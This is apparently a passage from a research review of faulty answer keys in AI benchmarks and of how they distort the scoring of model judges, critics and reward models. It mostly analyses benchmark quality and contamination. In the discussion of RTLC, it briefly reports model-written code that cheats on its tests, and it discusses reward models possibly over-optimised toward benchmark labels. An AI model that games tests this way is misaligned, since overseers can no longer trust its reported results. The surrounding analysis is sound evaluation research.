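The gap also affects provers used as evaluators. In one FOLIO item, a model wrote that "a pet dog is a type of pet", which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises do not support, so Zheng and colleagues' system marked a sound step as "unknown". Their system still did much better than two language models that judged the steps directly. On FOLIO, its F1 score, which combines the share of cases an evaluator finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, averaged 84% over the three verdicts. GPT-4o scored 45% and DeepSeek-R1 38%, often because they rejected correct steps whose justification was implicit.

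Mathematics has the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines benchmarks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and notes that automatic checks of the code cannot detect a formal statement that omits a hypothesis of the original problem or gets a definition wrong. A correct proof of such a statement may not solve the original problem.

Independent translations help, but they do not catch every error. For *HyperLogic*, a set of difficult Chinese logic problems, agents from two different model families each translated every problem, and a program computed the answers. The researchers warn that both translations can share a misreading and so agree on a wrong answer, so they had a human expert compare the formulas with the text using concrete situations. If the formulas allow a situation that the text forbids, a rule is missing. If deleting a rule allows a situation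 that the text permits, the rule was too strict. In the club example, someone would have to say whether a member may both sing and dance, and would notice then if the text was ambiguous.

Some problems remain in the corrected version of FOLIO. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, ran the prover Z3 on its 202 conclusions. Twelve belong to stories whose premises, as encoded, contradict each other. Z3 confirmed 186 of the other 190 labels, and the remaining four depend on unstated facts such as "bees are animals". That leaves 16 labels (8%) without clean confirmation, though most of them may well be what a sensible reader would choose.

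### Exam questions

Many logic benchmarks take their questions from exams, and the prover is of little use for checking those answers. *LogiQA* (2020) contains 8,678 questions from China's civil service exam, with answers from the official website. Five professional translators translated the questions into English, and three proofreaders checked the translations. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024) reports that ReClor has 6,138 questions from the GMAT, the LSAT and similar admission tests. It also describes LogiQA 2.0, a larger, re-annotated successor to LogiQA.

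Nobody seems to have published an audit of these keys comparable to the one for FOLIO, so a low defect rate in these sets is an assumption. It is reasonable to expect better keys than FOLIO's, since examiners review their questions and candidates have a strong motive to complain. But a question that had one right answer in Chinese can lose it in English if the translator renders a "some" or an "unless" loosely, and proofreaders who look for good English may not notice. Exams of this kind also ask which option most weakens an argument, which is a matter of degree that no formula can settle. A disputed key to such a question would need the same expert review as a science key.

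### Puzzles generated by program

In other benchmarks, a program first creates the formulas, computes the label from them, and then turns them into sentences with fixed templates or a grammar. This avoids having to translate sentences into formulas. The label and the text come from the same formulas, so they should agree unless the program has a bug.

The checks support this. Juran and colleagues re-derived the answers to all 11,376 true-or-false questions they took from ProofWriter, a set of this type, and Z3 gave the same answer as the key for all 455 problems they drew from another, FLD×2. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that a Z3 check of 1,000 generated problems from every configuration in its experiments found no failures. Vendrow and colleagues found no wrong keys in 600 questions from three simple logic sets in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language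 models, although nine questions in one set were badly posed.

Labels are more reliable when a program produces the text from the formula. In MALLS, a language model wrote both the sentences and the formulas, and 42% of the audited formulas were wrong. ProverQA takes an approach between these two, combining a language model with a prover. Juran and colleagues found that 99% of its 1,500 labels matched Z3's results and that translation errors caused the mismatches.

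Template sentences are also much easier to translate back into logic. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the prover's verdict matched the key more than 99% of the time on ProofWriter and on ProntoQA-OOD, another generated set, but only 71% of the time on FOLIO. *HyperLogic* reports that three leading models score between 97% and 100% on three sets of generated puzzles and between 84.5% and 86% on FOLIO. If wrong labels were as common in that FOLIO sample as in the audited set, and the models' answers disagreed with all of them, the wrong labels would account for more than half of the models' apparent errors. FOLIO's looser language probably explains much of the rest.

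Generated puzzles have safer labels, but they test less of what reasoning involves. *HyperLogic* argues that finding a faithful formal version of a problem is part of reasoning, and generated puzzles largely remove that part. Doing well on them shows that an evaluator can follow deductions, but it is little evidence that the evaluator can tell what a contract or a clinical guideline implies.

Generated puzzles can also have a correct label and a misleading proof. The program usually builds a problem around one chain of steps and records that chain as the solution. Juran and colleagues tested whether solvers need that chain. In FLD×2 problems with a stated depth of five steps, only about two steps on average occur in every possible proof, and a problem has between three and four different minimal proofs. In ProverQA, 8% of the easy problems and 54% of the hard ones can be solved with fewer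 premises than the recorded chain uses. This does not matter for an evaluator that judges only final answers, but a test that treats the recorded chain as the only correct solution will mark a critic wrong for approving a valid shortcut.

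## When the evaluator and the key make the same mistake

When an evaluator's errors are independent of the key's, false labels can only lower a competent evaluator's score. But an evaluator that shares the key's errors gets credit for them, so its measured accuracy can exceed its true accuracy, and it can outscore a better evaluator.

### What a shared mistake is worth

Take a test with one verdict per item, and suppose that every defective item has a wrong key that makes its label false. Let *d* be the defect rate, *a* the evaluator's accuracy on sound items, and *s* the share of wrong keys that it agrees with. Then

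apparent accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + *sd*

If the evaluator's errors are independent of the key's, it agrees with a wrong key only as often as it errs on other items, so *s* = 1 − *a*, which gives the earlier formula. If the evaluator and the key share mistakes, *s* can be as high as 1, and the evaluator scores higher than it would on sound items alone whenever *s* is larger than *a*.

Suppose that 6% of items are defective. Evaluator A is weaker on sound items but agrees with most of the wrong keys.

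| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items | 92% | 96% |
| Wrong keys it agrees with | 80% | 10% |
| Points from sound items | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| Points from defective items | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Apparent accuracy | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| True accuracy | 87.7% | 95.6% |

Evaluator A leads evaluator B by half a point on the faulty key but trails by eight points on a corrected one. The correction removes the points A had for agreeing with wrong answers in the key and gives B points for having rejected them.

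The weaker evaluator, A, scores higher overall if it trails B on sound items by less than (*s*_A − *s*_B) × *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 4.5 points with the values above. If 20% of items were defective, as in some of the harder science benchmarks, A could be 17 points worse on sound items and still score higher overall.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

One cause of shared mistakes is a common misconception, such as forgetting the second proton in the sulfuric acid question. Evaluators that answer the question themselves and then compare answers are especially prone to this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests this method and finds that it helps evaluators when their own answer is right, especially in spotting wrong answers. When their own answer is wrong, they use it as a faulty reference and penalise answers that may be correct.

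The writer and the evaluator may also have learned from the same textbook. In the NEET-UG case, an older edition of the standard school textbook supported the answer that the court rejected. An evaluator trained on that edition could have approved the rejected answer without making a reasoning error.

A third possibility is that the evaluator was trained on the benchmark's labels. It may then reproduce an item's keyed answer without working through the question. Some prompts also include the key as a reference answer.

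These causes should produce different results if a tester changes the item or looks at particular kinds of wrong key. The table shows whether the evaluator's unusual agreement with wrong answers should persist in each case.

| Test | Misconception | Shared textbook | Labels seen in training | Key in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key out of the prompt | persists | persists | persists | disappears |
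| Count only keys that are wrong through a clerical slip | disappears | disappears | persists | persists |
| Write a new question on the same point | persists | persists | disappears | disappears |
| Write a new question that invites the same error on a topic outside the book | persists | disappears | disappears | disappears |

Agreement with clerical errors is the strongest sign that an evaluator has memorised the key, because reasoning is unlikely to lead to the same errors. Some wrong keys in MMLU's college chemistry differ from the source's answer for no apparent reason. An evaluator that often agrees with such keys, without seeing them in the prompt, was probably trained on them. The new questions can't just be light rewordings of old ones, since a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the item. The textbook test is the hardest to run, because the tester needs to know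 what the evaluator was trained on.

### Evaluators that see the key

The effect of a wrong reference answer is the easiest to measure, because an experimenter can deliberately supply one. *Judging Against the Reference* replaced the right reference with a wrong one in four question sets and asked 13 judges to grade two answers to each question, one matching the wrong reference and one matching the original. The judges' own answers contradicted all the wrong references. The experiment counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference the judge was given, so accuracy with a wrong reference directly measures *s*.

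The judges differed widely on SciQ, a set of science questions. "Random" references are unrelated answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and "plausible" references are believable mistakes.

| Judge | Follows the right reference | Follows a random wrong one | Follows a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5–99.1% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 91.7–98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
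| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0–99.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6–99.4% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

The paper treats a judge that ignores the reference as a failure, which is fair if the task is to grade by the reference. But when the key may be wrong, a judge that always follows it is a problem too. If 6% of references were plausible mistakes, a judge with GPT-5's figures would score 99.3% against the key, although only about 94% of its verdicts would be right. It would score nearly the same with a perfect key, so the score doesn't show that the key has errors.

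At least in this experiment, the stronger and more deliberate judges followed a wrong key more closely. An older judge's departures from the key look like poor instruction-following, but they are also the only sign in its verdicts that the key may be wrong.

### Agreement with wrong keys as a sign of contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. High agreement with wrong keys is a useful sign of contamination, because a model that had only learned the subject would tend to reject them.

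Land and Bikel found the clearest case in benchmarks that ask which of several responses is better. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks near the top of one of the leaderboards, agreed with 78% of the labels they flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. If 6% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, those extra 40 points of agreement add 2.4 points to measured accuracy, which can easily change a model's place on a leaderboard.

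Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses, drawn from the same pool of public preference data as the benchmarks, so the training data may include some test items by accident. Or the developers may have over-optimised for the benchmarks without training on any of their labels. For example, a developer who keeps whichever of many trial versions scores best on a benchmark will tend to pick one that agrees with the benchmark's wrong labels. The responses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the developers have not released the training data.

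Reward models might also agree with wrong keys they never saw in training, because many of the flagged labels come from mechanical rules. In the RM-Bench benchmark, some items pair a "better" response that was forced to be concise with a detailed "worse" one whose flaw matters less than the other's brevity. A reward model that favors short answers would agree with many of these labels. This explanation fits Land and Bikel's finding that reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong keys on factual multiple-choice questions, but contamination limited to preference data would produce the same result. Land and Bikel recommend treating high agreement as a reason to inspect the training data, which seems right.

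*From Small to Large* tested for memorization more directly. It showed 14 models only the answer options of 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four, which suggests they had seen many of those questions before, though a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization probably does not account for most of their score.

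That result is little evidence about wrong keys, because they are a small part of any benchmark and a model could have memorised them all without much effect on its overall accuracy. A better test would use only the items with wrong keys and compare how often the model agrees with the key on questions it can and cannot reconstruct. A large difference would suggest that the model had been exposed to the items.

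### Do models make the same mistakes?

Misconceptions and shared sources matter more if models tend to make the same mistakes, especially now that models help write and check answer keys. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, takes its factuality labels from two language-model judges and keeps an item only if both agree. If both judges make the same mistake, it enters the key, and an evaluator that also makes it gains a point.

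*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

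The same pattern appears with images. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the rate fell to 26% or 27%.

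However, these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the key. If the key is wrong and both models choose the right option, the result looks like a shared mistake. Let *f* be the share of joint misses that arise this way and *g* the models' rate of agreement on the rest. Then

observed agreement = *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*

Wrong keys could explain the MMStar result without any shared mistakes only if they caused between half and two thirds of the joint misses. That seems unlikely, because the three models are small and make many errors of their own. To explain the 60% on MMLU the same way, wrong keys would have to cause 40% of joint misses. One pair of models missed the same 22% of the questions. Even if these included all of MMLU's defective items, about 6.5% of the test, those items would make up only 30% of that pair's joint misses.

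This reassurance does not hold for the best models. If two models both miss the same questions on only 10% of MMLU, defective items could account for the required 40% of those shared misses. A faulty key would therefore produce part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, because defective items make up a larger share of a strong model's misses. Their data probably also show a real tendency, but its size among the strongest models is uncertain.

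Kim and colleagues also examined judges whose own answers served as the key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### Studies of judges

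Evaluators also tend to disagree with the key on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three judges matched 91% to 93% of the labels, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means independence. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

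A small share of false labels could produce all of this. Suppose that each judge is right 97% of the time, that the judges err independently, and that 5% of the labels are false. Each judge then appears 92.3% accurate. Nearly all the judges disagree with a false label at once, so two judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.59 and coincide about eight times as often as they would by chance. A 5% rate is plausible. Land and Bikel's method flagged about 10% of the RewardBench 2 items they analysed, although a wrong label on an item with four responses need not reverse every pair made from it.

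When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random to test the effect of label noise, the error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used ten weaker judges that averaged about 63% accuracy. Such judges disagree with each other so often that a flipped label changes little. The test doesn't rule out a large effect on judges that are right nearly all the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also reports heavy overlap in judges' errors. It compares language-model judges with two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. All of them judged texts such as essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. For each decision model, the researchers took its 84 most confident wrong verdicts on graded criteria and checked how three language models judged the same cases. The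 language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been 50.3% and 47.9%.

Here too, "wrong" means different from the human label. Several people had rated 72 of the cases on which the first decision model made confident errors, and they had disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The possible causes that Rao and Callison-Burch list include rater disagreement, label noise, unwritten rating conventions, and tendencies that the models share from training. They cannot separate these causes with their data.

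*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite impression. Its judges read a long research report or the record of a coding session and decided whether it met one stated requirement. The errors of three leading judges overlapped on average by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict about coding, treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

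These figures are low but probably still above chance. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The correlation that Hossain and colleagues report corresponds to an overlap of about 42%, so the different measures don't fully explain why the studies disagree.

One likely reason is the quality of the labels. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, had two groups of people label every case independently, and settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. With fewer false labels, fewer correct verdicts are counted as shared errors. The tasks also differ. A judge can overlook a detail in a 49,000-token coding record for reasons specific to that judge, whereas several judges are more likely to share a misconception about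 chemistry. Rechecking the labels in cases where all three of Hossain and colleagues' judges were marked wrong would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

### Scores above the ceiling

If some of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a solver that always answers correctly cannot score 100%. In the NYU post, one of GPQA's creators uses this to interpret high scores. As a solver learns the subject, its score rises towards a ceiling set by the share of sound questions, assuming that it learns to answer those questions before it learns to match faulty keys. Any gain above the ceiling has to come from matching wrong answers, so it reflects skill at predicting question writers' mistakes.

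The post takes the experts' 74% agreement with the key as the ceiling for the full GPQA set. It estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, the filtered set, are sound, probably near the top of that range.

Scores on Diamond have since reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. The formula for shared mistakes gives the least skill at matching wrong keys that such a score requires. Even if the solver answers every sound question correctly, it needs

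*s* ≥ (score − (1 − *d*)) / *d*

| Defective share of Diamond | Ceiling | Faulty keys the solver must match to score 96.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 82% |
| 8% | 92% | 54% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% |
| 3% | 97% | none |

If a quarter of Diamond were defective, GPT-6 Astra would have to match 86% of the faulty keys. Solvers in the audits of other benchmarks matched far smaller shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched about 37% of the defective keys in MMLU's virology set, and GPT-5.6-Sol matched about 5% of the defective keys in HLE physics, where it had no answer options to choose from.

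The other explanation is that fewer items are defective than the expert agreement rate suggested. If 5% are defective, a solver that knows all the science needs to match only a quarter of the faulty keys, the share it would match by guessing among four options without predicting any mistakes. This explanation also fits the way Diamond's makers filtered the questions.

An estimate between these extremes is harder to dismiss. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI put the share of invalid Diamond questions at about 8%. If all of those questions had wrong keys, the best solvers would have to match more than half of them to get their scores. They could do that by predicting the mistakes or by recalling the answers from training. But an invalid question can also have a usable key. In the Kraus operator question, the wording and a coefficient are wrong, yet physicists still reach the keyed answer by elimination.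 A solver can do the same without making or predicting a mistake, so the share of wrong keys may be much smaller than 8%.

On present evidence, the simplest explanation for scores of 96% is that few keys are wrong. The scores do not show that solvers have learned to match wrong keys. The post's reasoning is still sound where the defect rate is known. To apply it to Diamond, specialists would have to re-examine the keys that the best solvers match, as well as those they miss.

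The ceiling also applies to evaluators. If 6% of labels are false, an evaluator that is always right scores 94%, and one that scores 97% must agree with at least half of the false labels. But an evaluator can score below the ceiling and still agree with many false labels. Evaluator A scored 91.3% even though it agreed with 80% of the wrong keys.

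## Benchmarks for judges and critics that inherit faulty keys

Many tests of judges and critics reuse questions and answer keys from older benchmarks. Their makers have a model answer the questions, then use the old key to label the answers. A wrong key becomes a wrong label in the new test. The error is harder to notice there because anyone who inspects the item sees two long responses and a note of which one is better.

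### From a source question to a pair

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench's pairs of responses from three sources. MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions with up to ten options each, supplied 154 pairs on knowledge. LiveBench, a benchmark that adds new questions every month, supplied 98 on reasoning and 56 on mathematics. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, supplied 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so that the two in each pair would be similar in style and a judge would have to look at their content.

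One of the MMLU-Pro questions shows how a wrong key travels. A hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres, and the prey follows the curve *y* = 180 − *x*²/45 until it hits the ground. The question asks for the distance travelled along the curve. The prey lands at *x* = 90, so the distance is

*L* = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2*x*/45)²) d*x* ≈ 209.1 m

This is option F, but the key gives option B, 198.7 metres. Land and Bikel traced the question to an older benchmark of university science problems, where the answer was correct. MMLU-Pro's makers introduced the error when they turned the problem into a ten-option question with distractors written by a model.

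GPT-4o then answered the question several times. In the two responses that reached JudgeBench, it set up the integral correctly but did not evaluate it, and instead chose one of the listed options, 198.7 in one response and 202.7 in the other. A program extracted each final answer, compared it with the key, and marked 198.7 right and 202.7 wrong. GPT-4o-mini also graded the responses, and Tan and colleagues dropped any on which it disagreed with the program. They added this step so that right answers in an unexpected format would not be marked wrong, but it did not check the key. The response marked right is 10.4 metres off, further than the one marked wrong, which is 6.4 metres off.

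### Inverted pairs and pairs with no right response

Neither response in the hawk pair is right. If GPT-4o had evaluated the integral and answered F in one of its responses, that response could have ended up in an inverted pair, with 209.1 labelled "wrong" and 198.7 labelled "right".

The model that writes the responses determines which outcome is more common. For a question with a wrong key, let *p* be the chance that the model gives the right answer and *q* the chance that it gives the keyed one. Every response that does not match the key gets the label "wrong", so if the pair takes one of these at random,

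chance that the pair is inverted = *p* / (1 − *q*)

If a model is right 60% of the time and gives the keyed answer 20% of the time, three in four of its pairs are inverted. On a question it can barely solve, where it is right 10% of the time and gives the keyed answer 40% of the time, only one pair in six is inverted. Very hard questions therefore tend to yield pairs in which neither response is right.

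JudgeBench keeps a question only if some of GPT-4o's responses match the answer key and others don't, which removes some wrong keys by accident. If GPT-4o always answers a question correctly but the key is wrong, all its responses are marked wrong and the question is dropped. A question with a wrong key stays in only if GPT-4o sometimes gives the same wrong answer. But the rule also drops every question with a correct key that GPT-4o always gets right, so the share of wrong keys in JudgeBench could be higher or lower than in MMLU-Pro.

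Pairs in which neither response is right particularly penalise judges that honestly declare a tie. JudgeBench marks a judge correct if it prefers the labelled response in both orders, or prefers it once and declares a tie once. A judge that recognises both hawk answers as false and declares two ties is therefore marked wrong. A judge that picked a response at random each time would be marked correct on a quarter of such pairs, and a judge with a fixed but irrelevant preference, such as for the response with more headings, would be marked correct on about half.

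Grading errors also produce pairs in which both responses are right. In one LiveBench problem, both responses work out that the integer values of (7*n* + 12)/(2*n* + 3) add up to 14. The instructions say to write the letter of the chosen option five times in a row. The response labelled "right" gives the number without the letter, and the other writes the letter eight times. In another pair, both responses correctly find that a cut through two touching triangles leaves four pieces, but the label favours the one whose argument contradicts itself. Land and Bikel attribute the error to GPT-4o-mini, which took the word "bold" as the final answer in a response that had repeated an instruction to print the answer in bold. The source keys are right in both cases.

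### How many labels look wrong

Land and Bikel's audit flags an item as probably mislabelled when stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to reject its label. The table gives the share of flagged items in JudgeBench and in parts of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, two other benchmarks for judges and reward models.

| Subset | Basis of the label | Items analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench Knowledge | MMLU-Pro key | 97 | 14 (14%) |
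| JudgeBench Reasoning | LiveBench key | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| JudgeBench Math | LiveBench key | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| JudgeBench Coding | tests that run the code | 37 | 1 (3%) |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | agreement of two model judges | 380 | 37 (10%) |
| RewardBench 2 PreciseIF | program that checks a stated constraint | 112 | 23 (21%) |
| RM-Bench Chat-Hard | errors planted in one response | 349 | 112 (32%) |
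| RM-Bench Code, three levels | tests that run the code | 1,729 | 10–12% |
| RM-Bench Math, three levels | key of the MATH benchmark | 3,974 | 1–3% |

The JudgeBench figures are based on very few pairs. The audit started with 249, fewer than the 350 in the original release, and analysed 241. It flagged 14 of 97 Knowledge pairs (95% interval roughly 9% to 23%) and 3 of 41 Math pairs (roughly 2% to 19%), so the difference between the two subsets could easily be chance. The gap between RM-Bench's chat and mathematics labels is far too large to be chance.

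A flag also does not confirm an error. GPT-5.4 weighed the arguments of models on both sides of each item and judged 81% of all flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel read the items with the strongest signals, including 12 of the 21 flagged in JudgeBench. They describe eight of those 12 in detail, and only the hawk question has a plainly wrong source key. The others include the two pairs with a grading fault and a question about the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is undefined in the real numbers but 4*i*√5 in the complex numbers. Another response lost because it used a software library that the test environment lacked. So 14% is a reasonable first estimate of the share of Knowledge pairs that need a second look, but it is probably too high as an estimate of the share with wrong MMLU-Pro keys.

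The method also misses some bad labels, because it cannot analyse an item on which every model gives the same answer. The shares therefore leave out 27 items in the whole audit whose labels every generative model rejected. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged most of them mislabelled.

Even a few such pairs matter in subsets this small. If all 14 flagged Knowledge pairs were inverted, a perfect judge would score 86% on the 97 pairs. If only the six with the strongest signals were inverted, it would score 94%. Each Math pair is worth 2.4 points, so one bad label can reverse the ranking of two judges.

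### Reading a judge's misses

Researchers who study a judge's errors rarely question the labels. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft ten verdicts on each JudgeBench pair and then criticise them before deciding. This raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.6%, which left 75 misses. Morandi read all 75, attributed them to the judge, and sorted them into four groups of about equal size: code written to cheat on its tests, wrong substitutions in mathematics, facts that the model did not know, and a preference for longer or more polished responses.

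The audit makes that unlikely. If its rates hold for all 350 pairs, about 30 have suspect labels, or about 17 if only strong signals count. Capable models tend to reject those labels, so a good part of the 75 misses may be disagreements with faulty labels. The group of unknown facts is an obvious place to look for them. Morandi attributes the misses there to facts the model was too unsure of to override its first impression, but a reader who trusts the key would see the same result if the judge were right and the key wrong. The inspection is weak evidence in any case, since Morandi also misnames some of JudgeBench's source datasets.

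### Where the bad labels come from

Land and Bikel most often traced bad labels to mechanical rules, which label a response as better because it passed a test or because of how it was produced. RM-Bench builds its chat pairs from a good response and a copy with planted factual errors, each rewritten in concise, detailed and heavily formatted styles. The hard pairs test whether a judge is swayed by presentation by giving the good response a shorter or plainer style than the bad one. The shortening often ruins the good response. For one prompt, which asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "better" response only restates the task in one sentence, while the "worse" one contains a working program.

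The three levels of RM-Bench use the same original pairs, so comparing them shows roughly how much of the problem comes from style. The audit flags 13% of chat pairs when both responses have the same style, 15% when the good response has the richer style, and 32% in the hard pairs. Failed plants and original errors should affect all three levels alike, so about half of the flags in Chat-Hard probably come from the shortening. In mathematics, where one response matches the key and the other does not, the audit flags only 3% of the hard pairs.

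Tests that run code are also mechanical rules, and they miss bugs. An RM-Bench problem asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The response labelled "right" ends with the two counts in round brackets, which in JavaScript returns only the second. The response labelled "wrong" returns both, so the labels are reversed even though no person wrote a wrong answer.

Some errors come unchanged from the source. A GSM8K problem states that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150. Other researchers later converted GSM8K to multiple choice, using wrong answers from 60 models as distractors. They kept 150 as the key, and the correct answer is not among the options. RM-Bench presents each response in three styles, so an error in one original pair can recur in up to nine test pairs. A mistranscribed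 fraction in one mathematics problem accounts for four of the 27 items whose labels every generative model rejected.

Other items have no single best answer, and converting a benchmark can create such items from sound questions. An MMLU virology question asks for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell. Of its four options, the keyed answer is that the virus triggers apoptosis, the cell's own programme for self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by a model, including one in which the virus makes the cell explode through rapid replication. This roughly describes lysis, which textbooks name as the main mechanism about as often as apoptosis. JudgeBench then paired a response that chose apoptosis with one that chose lysis. A judge that prefers the lysis response is marked wrong because of an ambiguity that was absent from the original four options.

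This last kind of noise does less harm in training data, where it averages out over many examples, than in a test, where each label determines whether a judge's verdict is marked correct.

### Labels for critics

A critic judges one answer at a time, so a wrong key cannot reverse the order of a pair. It can still cause a correct verdict to be scored as an error, depending on what the label records.

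| Benchmark | What the label records | Effect of a wrong final answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, reference shown | whether a response agrees with the reference answer | none on the label |
| VerifyBench, reference withheld | the same | the label no longer matches the truth |
| CriticBench | whether the reasoning and the final answer contain errors | a false label, unless a reviewer notices |
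| ProcessBench | the earliest faulty step, if there is one | none directly |

VerifyBench is the clearest case of a benchmark whose labels inherit errors from the answer key. Zhang and Martinez describe how at least two people compared each response with the reference answer, and a third settled disagreements. People were necessary because many right answers look different from the reference. On the easier half of the benchmark, a standard program that applies fixed rules gets only 67% of the labels right, mostly because it fails to recognise equivalent algebraic forms. Human labelling therefore removes most grading faults. But the labels record agreement with the reference, so if the reference is false, a response that repeats it is still labelled "correct". That label is right for a judge that sees the reference and has to check for a match.

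The same label becomes doubtful when researchers hide the reference and ask the judge to work out the correct answer. Zhang and Martinez did this in one of their three conditions and kept the human labels as the target. VerifyBench had reported that withholding the reference lowers a judge's accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. Most of that drop presumably comes from the difficulty of solving the problem. But wrong references also contribute, because a judge is marked right for following a wrong reference it can see and marked wrong for working out the correct answer when the reference is hidden.

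On the harder part of the benchmark, all seven models that Zhang and Martinez tested approved responses labelled "wrong" at least as often as responses labelled "right" when they judged without the reference. Judges with no skill would approve both equally often. The most likely explanation is that the wrong responses contain tempting mistakes, which the judges make too. But false references would produce the same pattern, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Specialists could check the references behind the 100 sampled responses with modest effort, which would show how much of the failure is due to the judges.

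According to *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), which used CriticBench's reasoning problems to test a detector of false model outputs, the benchmark's labels came from simple rules and GPT-4, and people decided where the two disagreed. If the rules compare a final answer with a key, as is usual for such problems, people review a label based on a wrong key only when GPT-4 disagrees with it. For example, if 6% of the rule-based labels were false and GPT-4 made the same mistake on a third of those, 2% of the labels would be false and never reviewed by a person.

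A label for the final answer doesn't show whether a critic found every error in a solution. One CriticBench problem lists a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks for the number of fruits. The solution counts the carrot as a fruit and then adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 to get 11. The right answer is 9. A critic that notices only the faulty addition, and would accept 10, still correctly judges 11 to be wrong. If the writer of the key had also counted the carrot, the key would be 10, and the critic would get credit for rejecting a correct solution with the answer 9.

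Shapiro and colleagues inspected samples from each group of CriticBench's reasoning problems and agreed with about 90% of the labels. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect critic would lose about 10 points. But the check was informal and was meant to show whether CriticBench's types of failure fitted the researchers' own definition of a logical error, so some of the disagreements may be about the type of error rather than whether there is one. The estimate may also be imprecise if the samples were small. For example, 90% agreement on 50 solutions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79% to 96%. The figure is a reason to audit CriticBench, but it is too uncertain to use in a formula as the benchmark's defect rate.

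In ProcessBench, a wrong final answer in the key does not change the label as long as the annotators judge the steps on their own merits. A benchmark's procedure can still let the key affect the data. MR-GSM8K searches for an error in every solution whose answer differs from the key, and LSR-Ben removes such solutions when they are sound. The safest choice is to keep a sound solution that contradicts the key, record that it has no faulty step, and send the key back for review.

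### Valid objections that count as false alarms

The most direct evidence on critics and flawed "correct" answers comes from a study of a different task. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on a document that a newer one has replaced. In a case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules, each test answer approved or rejected an application and cited the clauses behind the decision. The researchers built the answer key with AI help, then two of them checked it without seeing the AI's labels, and a third settled disagreements.

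The key's outcome differed from the human readers' in 18 of 60 cases, and the researchers dropped those 18. They also checked 40 answers that the test treated as correct and found that only 23 were. Most of the others were incomplete or cited the wrong clause, because the program that produced the key evaluated only one rule per case when a second also applied. In one of the dropped cases, the application met the limit on transformer capacity and the key's answer was approval, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation.

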